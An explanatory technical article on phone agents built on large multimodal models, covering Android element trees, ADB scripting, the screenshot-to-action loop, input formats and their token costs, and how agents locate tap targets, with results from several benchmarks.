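# Large multimodal models as phone agents: reading screenshots and acting by tap and swipe

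## From scripted phone automation to agents that read screenshots

A phone agent is a program that operates a smartphone for a person, through the same screen the person uses. The person states a goal in ordinary language, such as "set an alarm for 6:00 PM". One kind of phone agent, the screenshot agent, sends the goal and a screenshot to a large multimodal model (LMM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, including commands for a phone. The model outputs one action, such as a tap, a swipe or some text to type. The agent carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the process until the model outputs that the task is complete or the agent reaches its step limit.

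Software that taps through phone apps is much older than large multimodal models. It was used mainly for testing, according to the survey *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The crudest test tools tapped at random to see whether an app crashed. Others worked from a hand-made model of the app's screens, and some later ones learned from the behaviour of human testers. Outside testing, Tasker on Android and Shortcuts on the iPhone let people set a series of actions to run on a trigger such as a time or a place, and companies used tools that recorded a worker's actions and replayed them for jobs like data entry. Somebody had to work out the steps for these shortcuts and recordings beforehand, and often had to do so again when an app changed its interface.

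Why a small change can break a script, and why a screenshot might help, comes down to how Android builds a screen.

### The element tree behind an Android screen

An Android app builds each screen from Views and ViewGroups. A View usually draws something the user can see and touch, such as a button or a line of text. A ViewGroup is an invisible container that sets the layout of the Views and other ViewGroups inside it. Together they form a tree called the view hierarchy. *The Metamorphosis* (2022), a paper on detecting scaling faults in apps, explains that Android draws each parent before its children, so a button appears on top of the panel that holds it.

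Every element in the tree has attributes. *ActionBert* (2020), an early attempt to train a model on the meaning of interfaces, used four of them: the element's class (button, checkbox, image), its visible text, its resource identifier (a name from the app's code), and its content description. The content description is the developer's short note on what the element is for. It does not appear on the screen, but screen readers can speak it aloud.

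A tester can export the tree as XML, a text format of nested tags. Here are a few lines for the "new alarm" screen of an imaginary clock app, cut down to four attributes per element:

```xml
<node class="android.widget.FrameLayout" text="" resource-id=""
      bounds="[0,0][1080,2400]">
  <node class="android.view.View" text="6" resource-id=""
        bounds="[480,1500][600,1620]" />
  <node class="android.widget.RadioButton" text="PM"
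        resource-id="com.example.clock:id/pm"
        bounds="[800,700][960,820]" />
  <node class="android.widget.Button" text="Save"
        resource-id="com.example.clock:id/save"
        bounds="[780,2100][1020,2220]" />
</node>
```

The outer node is a container that fills a screen 1080 pixels wide and 2400 high, and it holds the 6 on a clock dial, a PM switch and a Save button. The bounds give an element's top-left corner and then its bottom-right corner, so the centre of Save is ((780 + 1020)/2, (2100 + 2220)/2) = (900, 2160). The 6 has no resource identifier because developers don't have to supply one. Real entries look much the same. One in *merged data1*, a dataset of phone screen elements on Hugging Face, is a text field in Samsung's messaging app with the identifier `com.samsung.android.messaging:id/category_name_edit_field`. The app's package name comes before the colon, and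 the developer's name for the field comes after the slash.

Android also provides an accessibility tree, the version of the element tree that it gives to screen readers and similar services. Android Developers' reference page *AccessibilityNodeInfo* says that its nodes "may or may not map one-to-one" to the view hierarchy. For example, an app can draw all twelve numbers of a clock dial inside one custom View, so the view hierarchy holds a single object for the whole dial. It can still report twelve separate nodes to accessibility services, so that a blind user can choose the 6. If the developer skips that work, the numbers exist only as pixels. Accessibility nodes also list the actions that a service may request from them, such as click, scroll or set text, so a service can operate a button without knowing where it is on the screen.

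People often confuse the view hierarchy with the accessibility tree, partly because of Android's own export tool. In e Foundation's copy of the Android source code, the component that writes the XML is called AccessibilityNodeInfoDumper. It goes through the accessibility nodes and writes out each one's attributes, with the bounds trimmed to the visible part of the screen. So the XML file that testers and researchers usually call a view hierarchy is the accessibility tree in another format, and it omits anything the developer failed to report to screen readers.

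### Reaching the phone from a computer

Scripts and agents usually control an Android phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a command-line tool that lets a computer capture the phone's screen and send it input. Android Developers' *Android Debug Bridge (adb)* describes three parts. A client on the computer accepts commands, a server running in the background on the same computer manages the connections to phones, and a daemon, a background process on the phone, runs the commands. Because the server handles several clients at once, a script can control any connected phone just as a person at the keyboard can.

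The phone's owner has to let the computer in. For a connection by cable, that means switching on USB debugging in a Developer options menu that Android hides by default, then unlocking the phone and accepting a dialog that approves the computer's key. Phones with Android 11 or later can also pair over Wi-Fi, with a QR code or a six-digit code. After that, three commands cover most of what an automation script wants:

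```
adb exec-out screencap -p > screen.png    # save an image of the screen
adb shell uiautomator dump                # write the element tree as XML
adb shell input tap 900 2160              # tap a point
```

### One alarm, scripted twice

Setting an alarm is a common exercise in phone scripting. The Android Open Source Project's sample scripts include SetTwoMinuteAlarm, which sets an alarm to go off in two minutes. Suppose the imaginary clock app opens on a list of alarms with an Add button at the bottom. Tapping Add opens the screen shown in the XML above, where a new alarm defaults to 12:00 AM. Three more taps, on 6, PM and Save, set the alarm.

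The usual way to script this is with selectors. A selector is a rule that picks an element by its identifier, its text or its position in the tree. The version below uses UI Automator, Android's framework for testing apps from the outside, and follows the syntax in Android Developers' *Write automated tests with UI Automator*:

```kotlin
uiAutomator {
  startApp("com.example.clock")
  onElement { viewIdResourceName == "com.example.clock:id/add" }.click()
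  onElement { textAsString() == "6" }.click()
  onElement { textAsString() == "PM" }.click()
  onElement { viewIdResourceName == "com.example.clock:id/save" }.click()
}
```

Each `onElement` line searches the accessibility tree for the first node that meets the condition, rechecking for up to ten seconds by default while the screen loads. The script clicks the node if it finds one. Otherwise, the search throws an error (ElementNotFoundException in Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeInfoExt*), and the script stops unless its author has written code to handle the error.

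The same task by fixed coordinates needs no tree at all:

```
adb shell am start -n com.example.clock/.MainActivity
sleep 2
adb shell input tap 540 2160    # Add
sleep 1
adb shell input tap 540 1560    # 6
adb shell input tap 880 760     # PM
adb shell input tap 900 2160    # Save
```

The author measured those points once, on one phone, and the `sleep` lines are guesses about how long the screens take to appear. (Coordinates are not peculiar to ADB: UI Automator can click an arbitrary point as well, as Android Developers' *UiDevice* documents.)

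Both scripts work on the day somebody writes them. They break on different days.

| What changes | Selector script | Coordinate script |
|---|---|---|
| Save moves to the top right corner | Still works: the search returns the button with its new bounds | The Save line taps the old spot, and no error appears |
| A developer renames the identifier `save` to `done` | The Save line finds nothing and throws an error | Still works |
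| The label "PM" becomes "p.m." | The PM line finds nothing and throws an error | Still works |
| A permission dialog opens after the tap on Add | With the dialog as the active window, the "6" line finds no match and throws an error | The tap meant for the 6 lands on the dialog or beside it, and the remaining taps follow regardless |

When the coordinate script fails, it still runs to the end and reports no error, but it leaves the phone without an alarm or with a permission nobody meant to grant. This is worse than how a selector script usually fails, which is with an error that points to a line. A selector script can also fail without an error, because its search returns the first match. If a new release puts a badge reading "6" at the top of the screen, the script may click the badge.

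UI Automator partly handles dialogs by letting the script author register a watcher, a handler that clicks Allow or Deny whenever a permission dialog appears. But the author has to foresee the dialog and choose the answer in advance, and a watcher for permission requests doesn't handle a request to rate the app.

In their ordinary work, test engineers find that scripts break when an app's wording or identifiers change. *Fragility of Layout-Based and Visual GUI Test Scripts* (2019) reports that, in one app's test suites, changed wording was the most frequent cause of breakage for scripts that used element attributes. In *Autoclick Tests*, Williams (2025) had to replace numeric identifiers in some of Android's own tests because the numbers kept changing.

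A program can set an alarm on Android without tapping through screens, by sending the clock app a standard request documented in Android Developers' *AlarmClock*. Many apps offer no open interface of this kind, as Liu and colleagues note, so an agent can operate them only through the screen.

### The screenshot agent's loop

A screenshot agent does away with the list of steps. Its author writes nothing about Save, PM or the clock app, only a loop that stays the same from task to task:

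```
history = "nothing done yet"
repeat at most 10 times:
    image  = capture the phone's screen
    reply  = model(goal, image, history)
    action = parse(reply)
    if action is "finished": stop
    execute(action) on the phone
    history = history + a note of the action
```

The harness is the code around the model that captures screens, builds prompts, parses replies and sends actions to the phone. The limit of ten is the step budget, the maximum number of actions before the harness ends the attempt. On the alarm task, the first image shows the list of alarms, and the model should tap Add. The second shows the dial, and the third and fourth call for taps on PM and Save. The fifth shows the list again, now with 6:00 PM in it, and the model should reply "finished".

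A model produces text, which must be parsed into a command for the phone. *GPT-4V in Wonderland* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) separates two problems. The model must first work out the right move, such as clicking the Amazon icon in a certain row and column, and then turn it into a formatted action with a location that code can execute. A model can describe the move correctly but still give the wrong location.

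The loop amounts to a policy, which in control theory and machine learning means a rule that gives the next action for whatever situation the agent is in:

action = f(goal, current screen, history)

Yan and colleagues write a fuller version for their system, MM-Navigator. With t counting the steps, g for the goal, s for the screenshot and h for the history, it comes to this:

a(t) = f(g, s(t), h(t−1))

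h(t) = f(a(t), h(t−1))

The same model picks the action and then, in a separate request, condenses that action and the old history into a new summary of a few sentences. The model also receives the screenshot twice, once plain and once with number labels drawn over the elements. Passing in every earlier screen would be the simplest design, but it takes a lot of computation, and most of what was on those screens is irrelevant to the next move. However, a summary can leave out information the agent needs later. If the agent reads a price in one app and has to type it into another, it will no longer have the price unless the summary included it.

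In the coordinate script, the next action depends only on the line number. In the selector script, the screen affects where the click lands or whether the script halts, but the order of actions is still fixed. The agent chooses its next action based partly on the screen. If the Save button moves, the new screenshot shows its new position. If the button's identifier is renamed, a model that works from the image alone receives the same input as before. If a permission dialog opens, it appears in the next screenshot, and the model can deal with it and then return to the alarm.

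A tap in the wrong place raises no error, just as with the coordinate script. The agent can recover, but only if the model recognises from the next screenshot that something went wrong. Unlike the script, the agent also needs at least one call to a large model for every tap.

The general part of these agents is their action space, the fixed list of actions they may issue. *AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gave its agent four basic actions (tap, long press, swipe, enter text) plus one to go back and one to exit, and used the same six in maps, email, shopping and photo editing. None of them is specific to a task, as "set alarm" or "send message" would be. The paper contrasts this with assistants like Siri, which work through function calls and access to the system's back end. A tap works in any app that a person can operate by touch, including a newly released one.

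Operating an app still requires knowledge of it, but that knowledge must now come from the model instead of the script, and the model may lack it. In a test by Yan and colleagues, GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, had to find the image upload function in the ChatGPT app. At the time, only the "GPT-4" setting supported uploads. The model failed to tap "GPT-4" first because it lacked this information, which a better list of gestures would not have supplied.

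### Three projects from 2023

In July 2023, Rawles, Li and colleagues at Google released *Android in the Wild*, a dataset of people operating Android phones. It holds 715,142 episodes, each a recorded sequence of screens and actions for one instruction. The team compared it with earlier datasets, and the largest of those whose instructions state a goal rather than step-by-step commands had 4,707 human demonstrations. Paid raters operated emulated phones with a mouse and keyboard, and the team asked them to imagine that a friend wanted the task done on the friend's phone. The recordings store every gesture as two points, where the virtual finger came down and where it lifted. The gesture is a tap if the points nearly coincide and a swipe otherwise.

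Earlier Android datasets paired each screenshot with a view hierarchy. Rawles and colleagues left it out of their dataset, for reasons that also apply to selector scripts. Most users never interact with the view hierarchy, so its quality tends to be poor and parts of it are often missing. Android lets only apps registered as accessibility tools read it. It also omits what an app draws on a canvas or shows in an embedded web page.

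The headline number somewhat overstates the dataset's variety. There are 30,378 distinct instructions, but about 87% of the episodes come from Google's own apps and share just 306 of them. The web shopping part has only 28,061 episodes but 13,473 instructions. The team's own two agents used text and icons that other software had detected on each screen, rather than raw pixels.

GPT-4V could take the screenshot itself as input. MM-Navigator, which Yan and colleagues published in November 2023, used GPT-4V with no training on phone tasks. They collected 110 instructions for iPhone screens from six people and split them evenly between two tests. In the first, the model described in words what to do next, and human judges accepted 50 of 55 descriptions (90.9%). In the second, it chose where to tap by naming one of the numbered labels drawn over the elements of the screenshot, and the judges accepted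 41 of 55 choices (74.5%).

The two halves contained different instructions, so the gap between them does not exactly measure how much accuracy the model lost in locating things. Individual errors do suggest that it had trouble with this step. In one case the model chose mark 15 for the ChatGPT app, which was under mark 5. In another, the plus icon it needed had no mark, and it named a wrong one. Both percentages are for single steps. If each tap on the alarm task succeeded 74.5% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed about 31% of the time. An agent that notices a mistake can do better, and the researchers expected many single-step errors to be recoverable. They reported examples of whole tasks, such as shopping for a milk frother on a budget of $50 to $100, but no whole-task success rate on the iPhone.

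AppAgent, published by Tencent in December 2023, measured success on whole tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 45 tasks in nine apps, including Gmail, Google Maps and Spotify, with a limit of ten steps per task. They left a tenth app, the photo editor Lightroom, out of the count because it was unclear when an edit was finished. When the model had to produce raw screen coordinates, it completed one task (2.2%). When it could name a numbered element instead, it completed 48.9% of the tasks. The element numbers came from an XML file that the agent received along with the screenshot, so AppAgent still relied on the element tree, though it no longer needed a person to write the selectors.

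The rest of the improvement came from notes about each app. In an exploration phase of up to 40 steps, the agent tried out an app's elements, compared the screens before and after each action, and wrote down what each element did. With those notes, its success rate rose to 73.3%. Notes made from watching a human demonstration raised it to 84.4%, and notes written by people raised it to 95.6%. The difference between 73.3% and 84.4% is only five of the 45 tasks, so the ranking of the two automatic methods is uncertain. The overall effect is more reliable, because information about the app nearly doubled the success rate while the six actions stayed the same.

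These figures describe GPT-4 in the year it gained image input, and are a poor guide to how well phone agents work now. Researchers have since trained models specifically to take in a screenshot and return a low-level action. *AppCopilot* (Fan, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including ByteDance's UI-TARS, which works from images alone, and AgentCPM-GUI, which is designed to run on the phone itself and was trained with Chinese apps in mind. In 2026 companies shipped agents of this kind on consumer phones.

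## What to show the model: screenshots, interface trees and numbered marks

At every step of the loop, the harness sends the model the phone's current screen as a screenshot, a text version of the element tree, or both. It can also draw numbered marks over the elements in the screenshot, so that the model can answer with a number instead of a coordinate. Researchers call this set-of-mark prompting.

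On the new-alarm screen of the imaginary clock app, a screenshot shows the model the dial as a person would see it, but the model has to estimate where the Save button is. The tree provides the word "Save" and the button's exact bounds, but it contains no 6 to choose if the developer never reported the dial's numbers to screen readers. With numbered marks, the Save button might be labelled 3. The model replies "tap 3", and the harness looks up the button's bounds and taps its centre.

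| Input | What the model gains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot alone | Icons, colours, pictures and layout, in almost any app | Exact positions, content off the screen, hidden state |
| Tree alone | Exact wording and positions, and whether a switch is on | The look of the screen, and anything the developer did not report |
| Screenshot and tree | Appearance together with wording and positions | Sound and movement; the prompt is also the longest |
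| Screenshot with numbered marks | Appearance, plus a number for each target | Targets without a mark, and whatever a mark covers up |

### How a screenshot becomes tokens

A language model processes tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. A multimodal model also has a vision encoder, which divides an image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers describing each one. Another component converts those lists into image tokens, which the language model processes alongside the prompt's text tokens.

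Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, is a convenient example. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that accepts images at their native resolution and a merging step that compresses each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a paper on searching across text and images, lists a patch size of 16 pixels for the smallest version of the model. One token therefore covers a cell of 32 × 32 pixels. For a phone screen 1080 pixels wide and 2400 high:

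width: 1080 / 32 = 33.75, rounded up to 34 cells

height: 2400 / 32 = 75 cells

34 × 75 = 2,550 image tokens

The Save button, at 240 × 120 pixels, takes up the area of about 28 of those cells.

Commercial models use the same kind of sum with different cell sizes and limits. OpenAI also counts 32-pixel patches, then multiplies the count by 1.2 to get the number of tokens it bills for GPT-6 Astra. Claude models use 28-pixel patches, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, and shrink any image that exceeds a limit on its longest edge or on its total tokens. Anthropic's *Vision* gives older models a lower pair of limits (the standard tier) than Claude 4.7 and later (the high-resolution tier). Gemini models work the other way round. Google's *Media resolution* lists a token allowance for each quality setting, whatever the size of the image. Applied to the same 1080 × 2400 screenshot,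 the rules give these figures:

| Model and setting | Size after any shrinking | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1080 × 2400 | 2,550 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 1080 × 2400 | 3,060 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 230 × 512 | 154 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 1080 × 2400 | 3,354 |
| Claude, standard tier | 706 × 1568 | 1,456 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, ultra-high | Set by token allowance | About 2,240 |
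| Gemini 3 and 4, low | Set by token allowance | About 280 |

Shrinking a screenshot saves many tokens because the token count is roughly proportional to the image's area. Halving both sides leaves 17 × 38 = 646 patches, about a quarter of the original number. OpenAI's low setting cuts the token count by 95%, but it also reduces a line of small print from 32 pixels high to less than 7, and the Save button to about 51 × 26 pixels. A model might still recognise a weather app from such an image, but it would have trouble reading the departure times in a bus timetable. The standard Claude tier shrinks the screenshot less, leaving the same line of print about 21 pixels high.

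All three companies associate their highest image settings with computer use, their term for agents that operate a screen. OpenAI recommends its "original" detail setting for small text and precise coordinates, and Google suggests "ultra-high". Anthropic advises developers who don't need the extra fidelity to shrink images before sending them. It also warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read.

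At the $4 per million tokens that Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5.5, one full-size screenshot costs about 1.3 cents, so a ten-step task with one image per request costs about 13 cents in images. If the harness keeps every earlier screenshot in the conversation and resends it with each request, ten steps involve 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 images, which cost about 74 cents before any discount for repeated input. Dropping old screenshots can therefore save more than shrinking the current one, and it keeps small text readable.

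### What the tree leaves out

With an interface tree, the model doesn't have to read pixels, but the tree is only as good as the information the app supplies. Missing labels are the best-measured gap. If a button shows only an icon and has no content description, the tree records only that something tappable occupies a certain rectangle, and the model has to guess whether the button sends the message or deletes it.

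In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how many of the elements that need a text description have one in two collections of Android screens. They counted an element as needing a description if it was visible, showed no text, and was either an image or something a user could press or fill in. In AndroidControl, a 2024 dataset of recorded phone tasks, 57.27% of those elements had a description. In Rico, a 2017 collection of screens from free apps, 17.74% did. The two datasets cover different apps and were captured differently, so the difference doesn't show how much developers improved in seven years.

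Even in the newer dataset, buttons had descriptions 72.26% of the time, but input controls, such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, had them only 27.21% of the time. Counting hint text, the grey prompt inside an empty field, raises that to 30.99%. Some unlabelled images are decoration and need no description, so the overall figures somewhat overstate the problem. But even among tappable graphics with no text of their own, 37.25% had no description.

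Test results may understate the problem of missing descriptions. Among tappable graphics without text, the ones people used in the recorded tasks had descriptions 9.0 percentage points more often than the others on the same screens, so an agent tested on those tasks gets targets that are easier to identify than the typical icon. A developer wouldn't avoid the problem by sticking to highly rated apps, because apps in Rico rated above 4.5 had slightly worse description coverage than those rated below 3.5.

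An element missing from the tree is worse than an unlabelled one, because the agent gets no rectangle to tap. Custom-drawn interfaces and embedded web pages are the usual causes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, found many such gaps while testing agents on DailyDroid, their set of 75 everyday tasks in 25 Android apps. In Clock, for example, their agent could not retrieve the control for choosing a time, and it also missed Calendar's title field and the place to type a search in Google Books. They had first tried a newer emulated phone with the latest Android version, but the accessibility service could not fetch detailed trees for most system apps, so they went back to Android 11.

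Sometimes capturing the interface tree fails. The standard ADB export waits for the screen to stop changing before it writes the XML. If a page has a moving playback bar, the screen may never stop changing, and the request times out. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built *AndroidLab*, a test environment for Android agents, hit this problem while recording human demonstrations. They wrote a replacement that reads the tree through Android's accessibility service. They also warn that some apps' trees load far too much content and others too little.

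Including too many interface elements makes prompts long, because each element adds tokens for its class, text, identifier and bounds. In *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026), Dong, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the prompts of two well-known agents from 361 moments in recorded phone tasks. The prompts for choosing an action averaged 11,400 tokens for T3A, which reads the tree as text, and 5,700 for M3A, which uses marked screenshots and a list of elements. The researchers counted with a text tokenizer, so the M3A figure may leave out the images. Still, the T3A prompt is several times the size of a full-resolution screenshot in tokens. Trees can be much larger outside phones. In *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on business web software, the outermost elements of a tree alone could take up tens of thousands of tokens.

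A harness can shorten the tree before sending it to the model. DroidPrefill, an agent by Dong and colleagues, converts the tree into a short menu of possible actions, such as "Tap [Add alarm]" or "Press Back", each labeled with a letter, and the model picks a letter. Compared with a text-based agent running on the same phones, DroidPrefill cut the time per step by up to 85.0% and raised the success rate by up to 24.6%. The shorter input was only one of the differences, since DroidPrefill also skipped most of the model's written reasoning. A menu built from the tree can't include actions on elements that are missing from the tree.

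### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot has none of these labelling problems, but it shows only what is on the screen. If the setting the user wants is thirty entries down a list, the model receives only the first dozen or so and has to scroll, and each scroll takes a step and another call to the model. Xu and colleagues tested agents with marked screenshots on several emulated phones and found that the agents did worse on the small Pixel 3a than on larger phones, which the researchers attributed to the extra scrolling. A tree sometimes includes off-screen elements, though long lists often create their entries only as the user reaches them.

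A screenshot can also leave a control's state unclear. A pale button may be disabled or just designed that way, and a switch's colour may not show whether it is on. The interface tree records these states directly. DroidPrefill's menu, for example, can describe a control as a Wi-Fi switch that is on and that a tap will turn off.

Apps can also block screenshots. If an Android developer marks a window as secure, as many banking apps do, Android leaves its contents out of any capture. The harness gets a blank area where the user sees an account balance. The interface tree often remains readable, because blind customers' screen readers rely on it.

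Screenshots also leave out sound and anything that appears only between one screenshot and the next. A message such as "Alarm set for 6:00 PM" can disappear within a couple of seconds. The AndroidLab harness waited three seconds after each action, long enough for a short message to come and go without reaching the model.

*OmniGUI* (Henry, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured what models gain from sound and video. Ten experienced Android users recorded 709 tasks in 29 apps, totalling 2,579 steps. At each step, the model received a screenshot and the screen video and sound recorded since the previous action, and had to predict the user's next action. It also received the correct history, so a mistake at one step didn't affect later ones. The best of eight models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, chose exactly the right action 66.4% of the time according to the paper's text, or 63.6% according to its results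 table. It got every step right in about a third of the tasks.

To find out where sound and video mattered, annotators first judged whether each step's screenshot was enough to determine the action. In 29.8% of the tasks, at least one step also required the sound or the video. One such task was to press Share in the Vimeo app when the narrator paused, but Gemini 3 Pro kept waiting through the pause. The 29.8% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary phone use depends on sound, because the researchers had asked for tasks that tested skills such as reacting quickly and tracking movement.

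On tasks where the screenshot was not enough, removing both sound and video lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 57.9% to 48.9%. Removing only the video lowered it by 7.9 points, and removing only the sound lowered it by 2.0. On tasks where the screenshot was enough, removing both made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 39.3% to 48.3%. So recording everything at every step is a poor default, at least for weaker models. A harness could instead capture video only when a task calls for it, such as when the user asks the agent to react to something that is playing.

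### What numbered marks fix

Numbered marks are a compromise between image and tree. In AndroidLab's version, the harness numbers every element in the tree that the user can click or select, and draws the numbers on the screenshot. The model chooses a number, and the harness looks up that element's exact position in the tree. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark for desktop agents, describes the benefit as easier grounding, the task of turning a description such as "the Save button" into a point on the screen.

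Marks largely solve the missing-label problem. An icon button with no description still has bounds, so it gets a number, and the model can recognise a picture of a paper plane as "send". But an element that isn't in the tree gets no number, even if it is obvious in the image. A harness can use an image detector to find elements instead, but the detector can also miss some, such as the plus icon left unmarked in the iPhone test by Yan and colleagues.

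On a crowded screen, the marks can also cover part of a small icon or a digit in a price. MM-Navigator, the system in that iPhone test, avoids this by including a second, unmarked copy of the screenshot, which adds an image to each step.

### Comparing the inputs

Xu and colleagues compared a text mode (a compressed version of the interface tree) with a marked-screenshot mode on 138 tasks in nine Android apps. Both modes offered the same elements and actions, with a limit of 25 steps, so the main difference was whether the model chose from text or from a picture. The apps ran offline on emulated phones with saved data, and every attempt began inside the right app.

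DailyDroid tests how much a screenshot adds when the agent already has the interface tree. Zhang and colleagues ran each of their 75 tasks on two OpenAI models, once with the tree alone and once with the tree plus a plain screenshot, for a total of 300 attempts. They limited each attempt to ten steps and checked the outcomes by hand.

| Test and model | Success with tree only | Success with image |
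|---|---|---|
| AndroidLab, GPT-4o | 25.36% | 31.16% |
| AndroidLab, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.84% | 16.67% |
| AndroidLab, GPT-4o with written reasoning | 33.33% | 31.88% |
| AndroidLab, Gemini 1.5 Pro with written reasoning | 31.16% | 15.94% |
| DailyDroid, GPT-4o | 26.7% | 32.0% |
| DailyDroid, o4-mini | 29.3% | 33.3% |

In AndroidLab, neither the interface tree nor the marked screenshot was clearly better. GPT-4o completed eight more of the 138 tasks with the marked screenshot than with the tree, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with it. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning before each action, Gemini completed 17 more tasks with the tree but did not improve with the screenshot. That suggests a limit of the models of the time more than of the inputs: they reasoned better over text than over pictures. The choice of tasks may also have favoured the tree, because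 AndroidLab checks most tasks for success by matching elements in the tree and so only works with apps whose trees are readable.

On DailyDroid, adding the screenshot helped GPT-4o complete four more tasks and o4-mini three more. With only one attempt at each task, differences this small could be luck. The individual failures are more informative. With the tree alone, the agent couldn't find the red button that ends a phone call, and it typed an emoji into a chat but never pressed send. The screenshot made the call button obvious. With the screenshot, the number of attempts with wrong predictions by the model fell from ten to seven for GPT-4o and from seven to three for o4-mini.

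Adding a screenshot did not reduce the largest group of failures, in which the agent failed early because it couldn't retrieve the app's elements. This happened in about a third of attempts both with and without a screenshot (25 of 75 for GPT-4o and 23 of 75 for o4-mini). The agent could act only on elements in the interface tree, so several times the model worked out the right move from the screenshot but couldn't carry it out. DailyDroid therefore doesn't show how well a screenshot works for an agent that can tap any point, and the researchers did not test the screenshot alone.

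Their cost figures also need careful reading. Successful GPT-4o attempts averaged $0.09 with the tree and $2.46 with the image added. Under OpenAI's published rule for GPT-4o, a 1080 × 2400 screenshot uses 1,445 tokens, which cost about a third of a cent at the price the researchers used. In their test, adding the image cost about 41 cents more per step, over a hundred times that amount. Most of the extra cost must come from how the harness sent, repeated or counted the images, and a better harness should cost far less to run.

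Newer models have replaced all the ones in these two tests, and OpenAI has scheduled o4-mini for shutdown. A more recent comparison, in *EntWorld*, covers business web software instead of phones. Agents did best with the screenshot and the tree together, next best with the tree alone and worst with the screenshot alone, even though the older business applications had incomplete trees. *WindowsWorld*, published a few months later, did not test the tree alone, on the grounds that trees are too incomplete for visually dense professional software.

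On this evidence, the safest design is to send the screenshot every time, add a trimmed interface tree or numbered marks when the app provides a usable tree, and let the model tap by coordinate when its target isn't in the tree. Coordinates matter most in apps like Reddit and Instagram, where DailyDroid's agent had a screenshot but no elements it could tap.

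## Finding the right place to tap

When the model decides to tap Save, the harness still needs a point on the screen. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UI-Ins*, define this step, grounding, as a function that takes a screenshot S and an instruction I and returns a point p:

p = f(S, I) = (x, y)

The tap works if p lies inside the element's rectangle. In the imaginary clock app, taps at the centre of Save, (900, 2160), and near its corner, (790, 2110), both hit the button. A tap at (900, 2090) lands 10 pixels above the button and misses.

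### Three ways to get the point

In the simplest design, the model that chooses the action also writes the coordinates. It receives the goal and the screenshot and outputs an action such as "tap (833, 900)". The harness converts the numbers to pixels and sends the tap. This design takes one model call per step, works without an element tree and can reach any point on the screen. The coordinates also add little text to the output. The phone agent model in *AgentCPM-GUI* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) averages 9.7 tokens per action.

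The hard part is expressing a position as text. A screenshot has no coordinates marked on it, so the model has to learn which coordinates go with which image patch. In *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider this the main bottleneck, and found that the mapping breaks down on displays with a higher resolution than those seen in training. They add tokens that work like gridlines on a map, so that the model can adjust a nearby reference instead of producing a coordinate from scratch.

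A second design splits the work between two models. *Aria-UI* (2024) presents this division as typical of agents at the time. A planning model receives the screenshot and writes an instruction such as "tap the Save button at the bottom right". The harness passes that instruction and the same screenshot to a grounding model, which returns only a point. In *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), for example, the prompt tells the grounding model to give the centre of the target as coordinates between 0 and 1, with three decimals and no other text.

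This lets a developer use a model that plans well but is bad at locating where to tap, and replace either model without changing the other. The grounding model can be small. Chen and colleagues paired GPT-5 with their own UI-Ins-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, and completed 74.1% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of whole tasks in Android apps. That result doesn't separate the grounding model's contribution from GPT-5's. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing so by testing several grounding models with the same GPT-4o planner. Its own model had the highest success rate on two benchmarks, but by a modest margin.

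The split requires an extra model call for each tap, and the planner must fit everything it has worked out about the target into its description. The wording of that description matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues rewrote the instructions of a desktop grounding test to describe each target by its appearance, function, location or purpose. Always choosing the best wording would have raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, by 76% relative to the original instructions. A real planner could not achieve all of this gain, because it would have to know in advance which wording works. Shi and colleagues tested four equivalent wordings for each of 564 elements. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the share of elements found with at least one wording was 17.4 percentage points higher than the share found with all four. Their training method reduced the gap to 14.8 points.

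In the third design, the model chooses one of the numbered marks described earlier instead of writing coordinates, which helps most if it is bad at pointing. In a test reported in *AgentCPM-GUI*, GPT-4o had to find elements in Chinese Android apps from descriptions of their function. It found 22.1% of them by writing coordinates and 44.3% by choosing among boxes from OmniParser, a program that detects text and icons in a screenshot. The paper's own model, which has only 8 billion parameters and was trained to write coordinates, found 79.1%.

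Choosing the wrong mark can send the tap anywhere on the screen, while a wrong coordinate often lands on a neighbouring control. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (Shi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model clicks a control labelled "LF" instead of its neighbour, "UTF-8", even though it correctly named "UTF-8" as the label to look for.

### What the numbers mean

Models give coordinates on different scales, so a harness needs to know which scale a model uses before it can use the coordinates. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) had to convert the outputs of five model families before running them on the same emulated phone. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test that includes grounding on Android screenshots, gives Claude models a 705 × 1567 pixel frame, almost exactly the size to which Anthropic's standard tier shrinks a 1080 × 2400 screenshot. The table shows the centre of Save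 under each convention.

| Convention | Where it was used | Centre of Save |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1000, or 0 to 999 | Qwen, Doubao and Gemini in the privacy study | About (833, 900) |
| 0 to 1 | Kimi in the privacy study | (0.833, 0.900) |
| Fractions of the original width and height | Claude in the privacy study | 900/1080, 2160/2400 |
| Pixels of a resized image | Claude in *GUIGuard-Bench* | (588, 1410) |
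| Pixels of the original screenshot | UI-TARS and GUI-Owl in *GUIGuard-Bench* | (900, 2160) |

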